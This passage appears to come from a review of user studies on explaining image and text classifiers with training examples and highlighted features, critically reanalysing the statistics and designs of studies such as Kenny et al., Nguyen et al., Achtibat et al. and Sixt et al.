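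Giving users control has a clearer purpose when they decide what counts as a good result. Kim, Glassman and colleagues (2015) report in *iBCM* that people got more satisfactory groupings of data when they could interact with the model. In one application, teachers grouped students' programming assignments for grading. A teacher can judge whether a grouping suits her needs, but a doctor can be satisfied with a corpus and still misunderstand the network.

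### A comparison that would settle the matter

To find out whether doctors need to choose, researchers should keep the network, the new patients and the highlighting method the same and vary only the corpus. Each clinician would see explanations from three corpora of equal size:

- **Her own:** patients whom she selected from her practice.
- **A colleague's:** patients whom another clinician selected in the same way.
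- **A representative sample:** patients drawn by an algorithm from the same hospital, with every outcome included.

The colleague's corpus is an important control because it is also hand-picked. If clinicians do better with their own, the likely reason is that they know the patients or took part in choosing them. If both hand-picked corpora do better than the sample, clinicians are good at selecting examples, and one clinician could choose them for everyone. The clinicians should choose their patients before seeing any new cases, so that they can't pick examples to support a conclusion they have already reached.

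The main outcome should again be whether users name the feature the prediction depended on. Half of the predictions should be wrong, so that the study can also measure whether users give wrong predictions lower ratings of correctness.

Choosing a corpus will probably make less difference than having an explanation at all, so the study should be able to detect a gain of 10 percentage points. With eight patients in each condition, that would take about 82 clinicians, as in the study of highlighting. If clinicians do no better with their own corpus, the study can show that they don't need to choose it only if the confidence interval excludes any gain large enough to justify the time it takes to choose.

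## What highlighting adds to an example

Few researchers have tested the same examples with and without highlighted features. The best positive result comes from bird photographs, where boxes around matching parts made people slightly better at judging whether the model's label was right. With everyday objects, the same kind of box made no measurable difference. The researchers in these experiments never asked people which feature the model had used.

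### Boxes on misclassified photographs

Kenny and colleagues recruited 163 English-speaking adults online to test their latent algorithm, which draws one box on the new photograph and one on a training image. The researchers sampled 24 ImageNet photographs that a network had mislabelled, all from familiar classes such as snails and lemons. Participants saw each photograph with its wrong label and a training image, and rated how far they agreed that the label was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eight correctly labelled photographs served as attention checks, which everyone passed.

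The researchers divided the 24 photographs at random into two sets of 12. To counterbalance the sets, they showed one group of participants one set with boxes and the other without, and reversed this for the other group.

| Group | Set A, average rating | Set B, average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 82 people | Without boxes: not reported | With boxes: 1.93 |
| 81 people | With boxes: 1.77 | Without boxes: not reported |

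The design is sound, because it allows a comparison of the same photographs with and without boxes:

effect of highlighting = ½ × [(set A with boxes − set A without) + (set B with boxes − set B without)]

However, the first result Kenny and colleagues report is that set B with boxes had a higher average rating than set A with boxes (1.93 against 1.77, p = 0.03). This comparison varies the photographs and the people but not the highlighting, since both sets had boxes.

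Suppose boxes have no effect, and people rate set A 1.77 and set B 1.93 on average, with or without boxes. The formula then gives an effect of zero, but the comparison in the paper still gives a difference of 0.16. Kenny and colleagues mention in a footnote that set B had higher ratings in general, and that one group, analysed alone, would show a significant increase with boxes and the other a significant decrease. The invented case produces the same pattern, because the first group's average rises from 1.77 to 1.93 with boxes and the second group's falls from 1.93 to 1.77.

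The published sentence may contain a mistake, because a comparison of set B with and without boxes would involve the same two groups of people. As printed, the sentence is not evidence that highlighting changes ratings.

The second result does compare the same photographs. Kenny and colleagues noticed that people found some of the wrong labels fairly plausible, and picked out the photographs with an average rating above 2, three in set A and four in set B. The four in set B averaged 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without (p = 0.036).

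That p-value is one-tailed, so it counts only differences in one direction. One-tailed tests suit studies where the researchers predicted the direction and would treat the opposite result as no effect. Kenny and colleagues call this analysis "ad-hoc", and the opposite result would have mattered, because lower ratings for wrong labels would mean that highlighting helped people notice errors. The two-tailed p-value is about 0.07. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from a fall of 0.02 points to a rise of 0.44.

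The researchers could also have run four tests of this kind, one for the ambiguous photographs and one for the clearly wrong ones in each set, but they report only one. A Bonferroni correction for four tests multiplies the two-tailed p-value by four, which gives about 0.3.

Another problem is that Kenny and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the ambiguous photographs and to test the effect of the boxes. They ran a clustering algorithm 500 times and the photographs consistently fell into the same two groups, which confirms that the groups are distinct but not that the selection was independent of the boxes. For example, a photograph rated 1.9 without a box counts as ambiguous if the box raises its rating to 2.3, because the overall average is then 2.1. If the box lowers the rating to 1.5, the average is 1.7 and the photograph is left out. The selection can therefore favour photographs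 whose ratings the boxes raised. They could have avoided this by asking separate people, who saw no boxes, to identify the ambiguous photographs.

The result also comes from only four photographs. If the box raised the rating of one by 0.84 points and had no effect on the other three, the average would still rise by 0.21. The test allows for differences between people, but it doesn't show whether other ambiguous photographs would give the same result.

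Even the comparison of boxes with no boxes may not isolate the effect of the boxes. The algorithm searches 50 training images for the best matching region, so the image it chose may sometimes have differed from the nearest neighbour shown without boxes.

### The pot pie labelled "lemon"

One of the ambiguous photographs shows a pot pie decorated with lemons. The dataset labels it "pot pie", but the network labelled it "lemon". The boxes mark lemon pulp in the photograph and in a training image of a lemon. Kenny and colleagues argue that people who see the boxes understand that the network focused on the lemons, so they reasonably rate its label as more correct. On this reading, highlighting calibrates users by raising their ratings when the label is partly correct.

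The argument is plausible for this photograph, which does contain lemons. But the boxes might also make a wrong label look right. The algorithm marks only what supports the network's label, so it leaves out the pie crust, which is evidence against "lemon". It would leave out contrary evidence in the same way if the label were false.

In another of the paper's examples, the network labelled an acoustic guitar "electric guitar". The matching region is the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the match looks convincing although the label is wrong. An attentive viewer may realise that the network neglected the guitar's body, which would have given the right answer, but others may see two similar fretboards and accept the label. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that highlighting could make errors seem less wrong, but they think this probably happens because some images have more than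 one reasonable label.

Their data can't settle this because the main analysis covers only photographs the network mislabelled. The eight correctly labelled photographs were attention checks, and the paper does not compare their ratings with and without boxes. A better test would include equal numbers of right and wrong labels and ask independent judges which labels name something in each photograph. Kenny and colleagues would have good evidence for calibration if boxes raised ratings for the pot pie but not for the guitar, whereas a rise for both would mean the boxes were misleading people.

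Perceived correctness is also weak evidence of whether users understand the network. A participant can decide whether "lemon" is a fair label by looking at the pie, without knowing which property of the lemon the network relied on.

### The same explanations with the boxes hidden

A larger experiment found that highlighting helped people with photographs of birds but not of everyday objects. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) built two image classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, that compare parts of photographs. Each classifier starts with the 50 training images nearest to the new photograph and divides every image, including the new one, into 49 patches. It pairs patches in each training image with patches in the new photograph, ranks the training images again by how well their five best pairs match,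 and predicts the most common label among the top 20. The two classifiers differ in how they pair the patches.

The explanation shows up to five training images from the predicted class, with boxes around the matching patches. Those patches determined the ranking, so the boxes mark parts that the classifier used. For each classifier, Nguyen and colleagues also tested an otherwise identical version without the boxes, which isolates the effect of the highlighting. Of two further groups, one saw ordinary nearest neighbours and the other saw a standard network's label and confidence with no explanation.

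The participants were members of the public recruited online, about 60 in each group. The experiment with ImageNet photographs had 354 participants, and the one with photographs of 200 bird species had 355. Each person judged 30 predictions as correct or incorrect. Half of the predictions in the pool were wrong, so guessing would give a score of about 50%. Before each judgment, everyone saw a few typical images of the predicted class, including the group without explanations.

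| Photographs and classifier | With boxes | Boxes hidden | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, EMD-Corr | 78.9% | 77.7% | +1.2 points (−1.6 to 3.9) |
| ImageNet, CHM-Corr | 77.2% | 77.6% | −0.3 points (−3.0 to 2.3) |
| Birds, EMD-Corr | 67.6% | 64.1% | +3.5 points (0.9 to 6.2) |
| Birds, CHM-Corr | 69.7% | 65.7% | +4.0 points (0.9 to 7.1) |

The intervals are new calculations from the published averages and standard deviations. They agree with Nguyen and colleagues' tests, which found significant differences for birds and none for ImageNet. The gain for birds is about one extra right answer in 30. It is more convincing than the result for the four ambiguous photographs because it appeared with both classifiers and each classifier's test used 600 photographs.

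The results probably differ because people already know what most ImageNet objects look like, so a benefit was hard to find with the familiar classes that Kenny and colleagues chose. In that experiment, the group that saw no explanation had the highest average, 81.6%, though it judged a different network's predictions on different photographs. Most people can't tell similar bird species apart, so boxes marking a wing or beak give them something useful to compare.

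With birds, the boxes mainly helped people reject wrong labels. When the classifier was right, the two groups who saw boxes were the least accurate of the six groups. Their higher overall accuracy must therefore have come from rejecting more wrong labels. The published averages imply that boxes raised correct rejections by at least 8 percentage points for each classifier, and users of CHM-Corr with boxes rejected 53% of its wrong labels. So the boxes did more than make predictions look convincing, although the pot pie example might suggest otherwise.

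Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people become more doubtful when they see boxes on the background or on uninformative parts of the bird. In the pot pie example, by contrast, the box was on an object that fitted the label. Highlighting may therefore raise or lower confidence depending on whether the marked parts look like good evidence. That would be useful if bad-looking matches usually accompany wrong labels, but an error can also have a good-looking match, as in the guitar example.

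The experiment still doesn't show that people learned what the classifier relied on. A box around a wing shows them where to compare two birds, which could help them judge the species better without thinking about the classifier. Boxes in random places on the birds would have been a useful control. If those boxes had helped as much, the benefit would have come from closer inspection and not from knowing which patches the classifier matched.

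### Records with named features

In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson tested a system that predicts whether someone leaving a pub is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It uses five features: the person's gender, their frame size, how much alcohol they drank, how long they drank and whether they ate. The system finds the most similar of 85 known cases and predicts the same outcome.

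Of the 110 people recruited, 89 completed all 12 trials correctly. Most had a background in science or technology. Each saw four kinds of explanation three times:

- the nearest case alone
- the nearest case with a table of its similarities to and differences from the new one
- the nearest case with the same comparison in words
- the nearest case over the limit beside the nearest case under it

Participants rated how good and how convincing each explanation was, and whether they would trust the system's future decisions.

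The first two kinds of explanation differ only in the feature comparison, and their ratings did not differ significantly on any of the three questions. Adding the comparison in words made no significant difference either. Gates and colleagues still describe the table as helpful because it scored higher than the pair of contrasting cases on all three questions. That result shows that people liked the table more than a counterexample, but not that they liked it more than the nearest case alone.

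By contrast, nine of the ten clinicians said it is important to know which features make patients similar. People can agree with this and still be satisfied with a case that leaves them to compare the features themselves. They can compare five familiar features almost at a glance. Gates and colleagues expect explanations of similarity to be more useful in complex domains, such as those where a patient record has dozens of entries.

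The table also couldn't show much about how the system worked. The system weighted all five features equally, so the table listed matches and mismatches but no importance scores.

### Predicting the network's label

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, asked people to predict a model's output instead of judging whether it was right. They told participants that a robot classified images but sometimes made mistakes, then showed them a photograph and asked which of two labels the robot would choose.

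Bayesian teaching treats an explanation as a lesson. The teacher has a model of the learner and selects examples that should lead this learner to the intended conclusion, in this case the network's label. Yang and colleagues used a version of the network itself as the learner model, on the grounds that such networks predict people's own labels well. The explanation contains two training images of the predicted class and two of the alternative. Each set of four gets a score:

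score = fit to the predicted class ÷ (fit to the predicted class + fit to the alternative)

"Fit" is how probable the new image's encoding is under the learner model if the image belongs to the same class as the two examples. If the new image has a fit of 0.6 with two flagpoles and 0.1 with two barns, the score for "flagpole" is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or 0.86. Under Bayesian teaching, the probability of selecting a set is its score divided by the sum of the scores of all possible sets. For the experiment, the researchers instead picked sets with the scores they wanted. "Helpful" sets scored above 0.8, and "random" sets had scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, so some were misleading.

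The same principle produces the highlights. The method covers an image with 1,000 random masks, each of which hides some pixels, and records the probability that the network gives to the label each time. The saliency map is the average of the masks, weighted by these probabilities:

map = Σ (mask × probability of the label) ÷ Σ (probability of the label)

Pixels get a high score if the network tends to give the label when they are visible.

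The experiment varied three things: whether the classes had names or were called "A" and "B", whether participants saw helpful, random or no examples, and whether they saw saliency maps in one of two styles or none at all. The researchers left out the conditions with both unnamed classes and no examples, because participants could only have guessed. That left 15 conditions, for which they recruited 631 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant predicted 150 labels, 100 of which the network had got wrong, and received no feedback.

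People who saw no explanation mostly assumed that the network would choose the label they would choose themselves. Yang and colleagues call this belief projection, and it works only when the network is right. The table compares this group with people who saw class names, helpful examples and maps. The last row is a new calculation that assumes the network is right 76% of the time, about the accuracy that Nguyen and colleagues give for the same kind of network on ImageNet.

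| Labels predicted correctly | No explanation (76 people) | Full explanation (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| When the network was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the network was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| In the experiment overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| If the network were right 76% of the time | 73% | 71% |

The full explanation raised overall accuracy by 5 points, but the network was wrong in two thirds of the test cases. If people's success rates stayed the same with other photographs, the explanation would help overall only with a network that is right less than about 64% of the time. With a more accurate network, people would do better by assuming that it agrees with them. That strategy requires no understanding of the network, and it misses the network's errors, which users most need to catch.

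Yang and colleagues then separated the effects of the saliency maps and the examples. The maps made people better at predicting the network's errors but worse at predicting its right answers. Having examples made no significant difference on average. Compared with random examples, helpful ones improved predictions of right answers but had no significant effect on predictions of errors.

The benefits also depended on how familiar people were with the classes. Examples helped most when the network was right and people found the classes hard to tell apart, such as two breeds of terrier, while maps were most useful for familiar classes that the network got wrong. In one photograph of a barn that the network labelled "flagpole", the map highlighted the weathervane more than the building, which could alert anyone who knows what a barn looks like. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022)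 proposes that people interpret a map by comparing it with the regions they would expect for each label. The researchers measured these expectations by asking people to draw the regions themselves.

This experiment isolates highlighting, because some groups saw the same images without maps. But the reported effect of the maps averages over all the conditions, including those in which 212 of the 631 participants saw no examples. It therefore combines the effect of adding highlights to examples with the effect of highlights shown without examples. The maps also covered the new photograph and the examples together, so the results can't show which set of highlights helped.

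Participants can often predict the network's label correctly without noticing any feature it used. The selection rule starts from that label and picks examples that make the new image resemble that class, so a participant can often be right by choosing whichever pair of examples looks closer to the image. The highlights on the new photograph can also reveal the answer, since they show what supported the network's label.

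### Analogies and marked words

The risk of giving away the answer is greater in a study of models that score how similar two sentences are. In *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022) compared two new ways to explain such a score. The first marks the words that contribute most to the distance between the sentences. In "A man is playing a harp" and "A man is playing a keyboard", it marks the two instruments. The second shows analogies, which are other pairs of sentences with a similar relationship. The selection rule favours pairs that are nearly the same distance apart as the original pair, differ in the same direction in a latent space, and are somewhat varied.

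The 41 participants mostly had backgrounds in data science, engineering or business analytics. They answered 30 questions about ten pairs of sentences, using the two new explanation methods, a simpler version of each, and an existing method for choosing examples. For each question they predicted whether the model rated the pair as similar, somewhat similar or dissimilar, or answered "can't say". Both new methods led to significantly more correct predictions than the other three. Analogies did slightly better than marked words, but the difference was not significant.

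Participants could, however, have copied the numbers they were shown without reading the sentences. The analogies came with the model's own similarity scores, and the selection rule had chosen pairs with scores close to the one in question. The marked words came with an estimate of the model's score. Ramamurthy and colleagues argue that participants used their own judgment and had no way of knowing how accurate the numbers were. Even so, part of the advantage may come from more accurate numbers rather than more informative examples or words.

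The study did not test what highlighting adds, since no group saw analogies with the important words marked. A couple of participants said they would have liked both. Some found the examples more reliable, and others preferred the brevity of the marked words. Those comments are a reason to test the combination, but they don't show that it would improve predictions.

Researchers could make copying less useful by showing people the explanation and then asking them to predict the output for an altered input, a task that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) calls counterfactual simulation. For the pot pie, people might predict how the network would label the photograph if mushrooms replaced the lemon slices. The boxes would not contain the answer, which researchers could check by running the network on the altered photograph. People who answered many such questions correctly would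 show that they knew what the network relied on, at least for the features the researchers changed.

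## Tests in which users must detect a feature planted in the data

Researchers can plant a misleading feature in the training data, ask people what the model relied on, and mark their answers right or wrong. In these tests, people generally did better with highlighted training examples than with highlights alone. The gains were clearest when the planted feature occupied its own part of the image or text. When several features shared the same pixels, the highlighted examples misled most people.

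### Making sure of the right answer

Suppose researchers add a hospital code to the prostate cancer records and give code B to nearly all the men who died. A network can use the code to reduce its loss, but the code may have little influence if the other entries already predict death well. The researchers would then mark a doctor correct for wrongly answering "the hospital code" and mark a doctor wrong for noticing that the network ignores it. They therefore have to confirm that the predictions change when they change only the code in some records.

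Achtibat and colleagues made such a check with two image classifiers trained on photographs with a black border. In the first model's training data, the border appeared only in some classes, so it helped to identify them. In the second model's data, it appeared in every photograph and carried no information. In the pictures that participants later saw, cropping out the border lowered the first model's score for the class by an average of 31.2%, and always by at least 20%. The second model's score fell by an average of 0.3%. A lower score shows that the border contributed to the prediction, even if the label stays the same.

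The answer is less clear when a model uses a feature only slightly. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) used pictures of two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. The position of the legs defines the animal. The researchers planted two further clues. Stretchies were more often red when the legs were in an ambiguous position, and their blocks were mostly rounder when the position was clear. Because a program draws the pictures, the researchers could change one attribute at a time and record how the trained model responded.

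| Attribute changed | Role in the training data | Predictions reversed | Typical change in score | Consistency of direction (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | Defines the animal | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Colour of the animal | Planted | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Shape of the blocks | Planted | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Bending of the body | Unrelated | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Rotation of the body | Unrelated | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
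| Background colour | Unrelated | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

Sixt and colleagues count legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture (bending and rotation) as irrelevant. The figures clearly support this for legs and colour. But changing the shape reversed hardly more predictions than bending the body did, and it typically changed the score slightly less. Shape differs from posture mainly in that changing it moves the score in a fairly consistent direction. The usual definition of model reliance requires only that changing a feature changes the prediction, so a participant could reasonably call posture relevant.

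### Words planted in film reviews

Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted words in film reviews and asked nine graduate students to find them. The students worked on language processing or machine learning at the researchers' own institutions and had experience with similar models. There were three kinds of planted words:

- **Adjectives:** the researchers inserted one of six neutral adjectives, such as "cinematic" or "bizarre", into positive reviews.
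- **First names:** they replaced names in positive reviews with one of six common ones, such as "Jacob" or "Emma".
- **Pronouns:** they kept male pronouns only in positive reviews and female pronouns only in negative ones, and replaced the rest with "they", "them" or "their".

In the test reviews, the planted words no longer indicated the reviewer's opinion, so a model that relied on them would make mistakes. For each kind of word, a student saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified, with one of three explanations. One showed the training reviews that had most influenced the prediction, another used Integrated Gradients to highlight words in the misclassified review, and a third, combined explanation highlighted words in the influential training reviews. The researchers told the students to look for words that went with positive or negative reviews, but didn't tell them which words.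 The students could also type in their own texts and see how the model classified them.

| Explanation | Planted words identified | Words linked to the right opinion | Texts tried on the model | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential reviews alone | 3.7% | 100% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlights in the new review alone | 31.6% | 100% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential reviews with highlights | 47.0% | 94.5% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

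Influential reviews alone barely helped. The nine people who saw them found an average of 3.7% of the words, the same average as if one person had found a third of the words and the other eight had found none. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report that most students gave up early with this explanation. That is understandable, because "cinematic" doesn't look suspicious in a film review.

Only the highlighting varies in the comparison between influential reviews with and without highlights, and the difference of 43 percentage points is very large. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report neither a significance test nor the individual scores needed to run one. An average of 47% means that at least five of the nine students found something. A sign test would give a p-value of 0.004 if all nine did better with the highlights, but 0.06 if only five did and the other four did equally well either way. The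 benefit is probably real, but the averages are not enough to prove it.

The combined explanation's advantage over highlights in the new review is much less certain. One student who found every word with the combined explanation and none with the other would account for 11 of the 15 points. The two conditions also used different highlighting methods, plain gradients for the training reviews and Integrated Gradients for the new one, so the gap may not come from the training reviews at all.

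Each student saw each explanation once and each kind of word once. The researchers paired them at random and do not report how often each pair occurred, which adds more uncertainty. If they drew the pairs independently for each student, the combined explanation had only about a 9% chance of being paired with each kind exactly three times.

Suppose that people find 70% of planted pronouns and 20% of the other words, whatever explanation they see. An explanation that five students used with pronouns and four with other words would score 48%. One that two students used with pronouns and seven with other words would score 31%, even though the two explanations are equally good. That gap is about the same as the real one between the combined explanation and highlights in the new review. Chance pairings can't plausibly explain a score of 3.7%. The researchers could have removed the problem by assigning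 three students to every pair.

The scores are harder to interpret because students could query the model freely. A student who suspected "Jacob" could put the name into a negative review and see whether the label changed, which directly tests whether the model relies on it. Students tried more texts with the combined explanation, and their success per text was similar with both kinds of highlights (1.6 points for the combined explanation and 1.4 for highlights in the new review). The combined explanation may have helped students choose better candidates, or it may only have kept them testing for longer. A group that could query the model without any explanation would have shown how well people do with queries alone, and a fixed number of queries would have made the three conditions easier to compare.

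Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not report checking that the model used each planted word. It probably used most of them, because they were very reliable clues in training. But if it had learned to use "cinematic" and not "bizarre", a student who tested both and correctly named only "cinematic" would have lost marks.

### A border that only one model used

The border study had many more participants. Achtibat and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned 25 at random to each of five explanations. Everyone saw explanations for 14 pictures, seven from each model, and judged for each one whether the black border affected the prediction.

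The combined explanation, made with Concept Relevance Propagation, showed the four most relevant inner features, each with its own heatmap, the matching part of the picture, masked reference images and a short label in words. The other groups saw a single heatmap made by one of four methods, including Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of a picture, and Integrated Gradients, which scores individual pixels. The true positive rate is the share of "yes" answers when the model used the border, and the true negative rate is the share of "no" answers when it did not.

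| Explanation | True positive rate | True negative rate | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Relevance Propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

With Integrated Gradients, people answered "yes" about half the time whether or not the model used the border, so the heatmaps gave them almost no information. Grad-CAM helped them notice the border's influence, but they also reported an influence in nearly half of the pictures where there was none. With the combined explanation, they noticed the influence more often and raised fewer false alarms, but they still reported an influence for more than a quarter of the unaffected predictions.

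Accuracy was significantly higher with the combined explanation than with any other method, with p-values below 0.0008. Each person gave 14 answers, so a test that treated all 350 answers in a group as independent would exaggerate the evidence. Achtibat and colleagues appear to have avoided this. They report a standard error of 3.4 points for accuracy with the combined explanation, whereas 350 independent answers would give 2.1. Using one score per person reproduces both the larger error and the p-value for the comparison with Grad-CAM. Calculated this way, the advantage over Grad-CAM is 17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 27.

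The errors published for the true positive and true negative rates are probably too small. They match the errors expected from 175 independent answers (25 people times seven pictures), so they don't account for differences between people. For the combined explanation's accuracy, accounting for those differences makes the error 1.6 times as large. A similar correction would widen the margins around 89.1% and 72.6% without changing the order of the methods.

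Achtibat and colleagues also say that they chose 25 people per group so that the differences in accuracy would become significant. This is ordinary practice if they planned it from a pilot, but if they kept recruiting until the tests succeeded, the p-values are too low, because repeated testing makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance. The advantage is probably too large for repeated testing to explain all of it. It also remains significant after correcting for four comparisons, which raises the p-value from 0.0008 to about 0.003.

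A developer who relied on people's ratings in the border study would have rejected the combined explanation, which worked best. People rated it the least clear, which Achtibat and colleagues attribute to the amount of information it contains. Integrated Gradients produced the highest confidence but the worst accuracy. The ten clinicians who judged SimplEx gave only opinions of this sort.

The study doesn't show which part of the combined explanation helped, because no group saw only the reference images, only the separate heatmaps or only the labels. The closest comparison is with the group that saw one heatmap from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, since the combined explanation splits that calculation into concepts. This group was right 56.6% of the time, so the additions together raised accuracy by 24 percentage points. The labels may account for much of that gain. A program suggested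 them and the researchers edited some, so people who saw the combined explanation could read a description of what the model had detected, while everyone else had to interpret colours.

The border was also an easy feature to highlight. It was nine pixels wide in a 224 × 224 pixel image, so it covered about 15% of the area. It was always in the same place and did not overlap the object. A participant only had to check whether the marks lay along the edge.

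### Examples alone, highlights alone and both

The human study in *CRAFT* (2022) has the comparison groups that the border study lacks. CRAFT splits a network's inner activity into concepts and shows each one through image crops in which it is strong. It can also mark where a concept appears in a particular picture. Participants saw pictures with the model's predictions and tried to work out the rule behind them. They then predicted the model's output for new pictures, in three sessions.

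One task used photographs of huskies and wolves from an older experiment, which Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) describe in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. The wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not, so a model trained on the photographs can rely on snow. The other tasks used leaves that untrained people find hard to classify, and two similar species of fox. The table gives the average over the three sessions.

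| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM highlights alone | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Concept examples alone | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| Concept examples with highlights | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

Adding highlights to the examples raised scores by almost ten points for huskies and wolves, by less than two for leaves, and not at all for foxes. *CRAFT* reports no significance test for these differences in its main results, so the gains are uncertain, especially the one for leaves. Highlights may have helped most with huskies and wolves because snow lies in the background, where a highlight can separate it from the animal, and most people can name it as soon as they see it marked. In the fox task, people did worse with any of these explanations than with none.

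The task scores only how well people predict the model's output. People who saw the same kinds of pictures and predictions without an explanation were right only 62% of the time, so recognising the animals was not enough to predict the output. Those who reached 95% must have learned something close to the model's actual rule, though the score doesn't show whether they would have described it as "snow".

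Alqaraawi and colleagues isolated the effect of highlighting more strictly, with 64 participants who had a technical background. They predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they saw 12 similar training images, labelled with the network's successes and errors. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps on the training images, but nobody saw one on the photograph they were judging, so the highlights couldn't reveal the answer.

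People with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). The gain is less than one photograph in 14, and its 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 11 points. Both groups would have done better by always answering "yes", which would have scored 71% because the network reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, four of them wrongly. Participants might have guessed this rule from the training images, since the network had reported the animal in nine of every 12.

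The heatmaps had a much larger effect on which features participants thought the network was sensitive to. With heatmaps, 83.9% of the features they listed were things that a heatmap can mark, such as ears, legs or a saddle. Without heatmaps, the share was 54.6%, and people more often mentioned background, colour or image quality. Alqaraawi and colleagues planted no feature and did not establish which ones the network used, so it is unknown whether the heatmaps made participants' beliefs more accurate. They warn that heatmaps may draw attention away from properties of the whole image, such as contrast or lighting.

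### When the marked region contains several features

Sixt and colleagues used their abstract animals to test explanations against a simple alternative. They recruited 240 people online, showed each person a set of 50 pictures and asked whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model: legs, colour, background, posture and block shape. They registered their hypotheses and tests before collecting data.

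One group saw plain pictures, sorted by the model's output into five columns from "very certain Peeky" to "very certain Stretchy". A second group saw example pictures for five automatically discovered concepts, with each concept's region highlighted. A third saw pictures of animals altered step by step, using the model's own inverse, to raise or lower the model's score.

| Attribute | Plain pictures (71 people) | Examples with highlighted regions (59 people) | Altered pictures (62 people) |
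|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 85.9% | 45.8% | 100% |
| Colour | 59.2% | 32.2% | 82.3% |
| Background | 95.8% | 18.6% | 79.0% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 32.2% | 90.3% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 32.2% | 71.0% |
| Average | 80.8% | 32.2% | 84.5% |

People who saw examples with highlights did worse on every attribute than if they had guessed, which would give 50%. The difference from plain pictures was significant (p < 0.001). It remains when shape and posture, whose status is doubtful, are left out. The averages for the other three attributes are 80% and 32%, almost the same as for all five.

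Sixt and colleagues excluded 21 of the 80 people who saw highlights and nine of the 80 who saw plain pictures, because their written answers showed that they had misunderstood the task. Even if those 21 had answered everything correctly and those nine everything wrongly, the group with highlights would have averaged 50% and the group with plain pictures 72%.

The written answers suggest that the highlights failed because an animal's colour, shape and posture all occupy the same pixels. One participant saw the animal marked without its background and concluded that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". Others expected the method to mark only the legs if the legs mattered, so they took a highlight over the whole animal as evidence that the legs didn't matter. Nauta and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a bird classifier that matched patches of a photograph.

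The researchers deliberately made this experiment hard for highlighting by choosing overlapping features, which they expected region-based explanations to struggle with. The concepts were also only weakly related to the model's output, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.34, so even perfect highlights would have described something of limited importance to the prediction. The plain pictures had a further advantage over the examples because their order revealed the model's output. The result therefore shows that a combined explanation can do worse than a sorted set of pictures, which takes almost no effort to produce, but not that adding highlights to the same examples makes people worse at the task.

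The altered pictures may help people tell overlapping features apart. As the model's score rises or falls, the legs, colour and block shape change visibly, while the background stays nearly constant. People could therefore see the colour change without interpreting a marked region, and they recognised that colour was relevant more often than people shown plain pictures (82% against 59%, p = 0.03). However, the background changed very slightly, and some people wrongly concluded that it mattered. Overall, the group shown altered pictures did not do significantly better than the group shown plain ones.

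### Confirming a suspicion and discovering an unsuspected feature

Users who don't already suspect a feature have to think of it before they can confirm it. These studies differ greatly in how much of that first step the researchers had already done for them.

| Study | What people knew beforehand | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Achtibat and colleagues | The exact feature, a black border | Say whether it affected each prediction |
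| Sixt and colleagues | A list of five attributes | Mark each as relevant or irrelevant |
| Pezeshkpour and colleagues | That the model might use particular words | Name the words |
| *CRAFT* | The model's predictions for sample pictures | Work out a rule and predict new outputs |

The scores are not comparable across these tasks. A person who guesses will be right about the border half the time, but will almost never pick "cinematic" out of the thousands of words in a set of reviews. Finding 47% of the planted words is therefore better evidence that users discovered the feature than being right about the border 81% of the time, even though the film review study was much smaller and less well controlled.

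The border study is best read as a test of whether people can confirm that a model relied on a feature they have been told about. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that telling participants about the border may have affected the results, and they suggest studying unexplored model behaviour next. If the question had been "What did the model rely on?", participants might never have considered the border, because people looking at a photograph of a dog usually attend to the dog.

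Confirmation is still useful, for example to a hospital that has changed its scanner and may want to know whether a model reacts to the new machine's images. But explanations are unreliable for checking a long list of suspected features. Suppose the hospital suspects 20 features and the model uses only one. At the rates for the combined explanation in the border study, a user would correctly flag that feature about nine times in ten, but would also flag about five of the 19 that the model ignores. Where possible, it is safer to change each suspected feature and run the model again, as the students who examined film reviews could do by typing a sentence.

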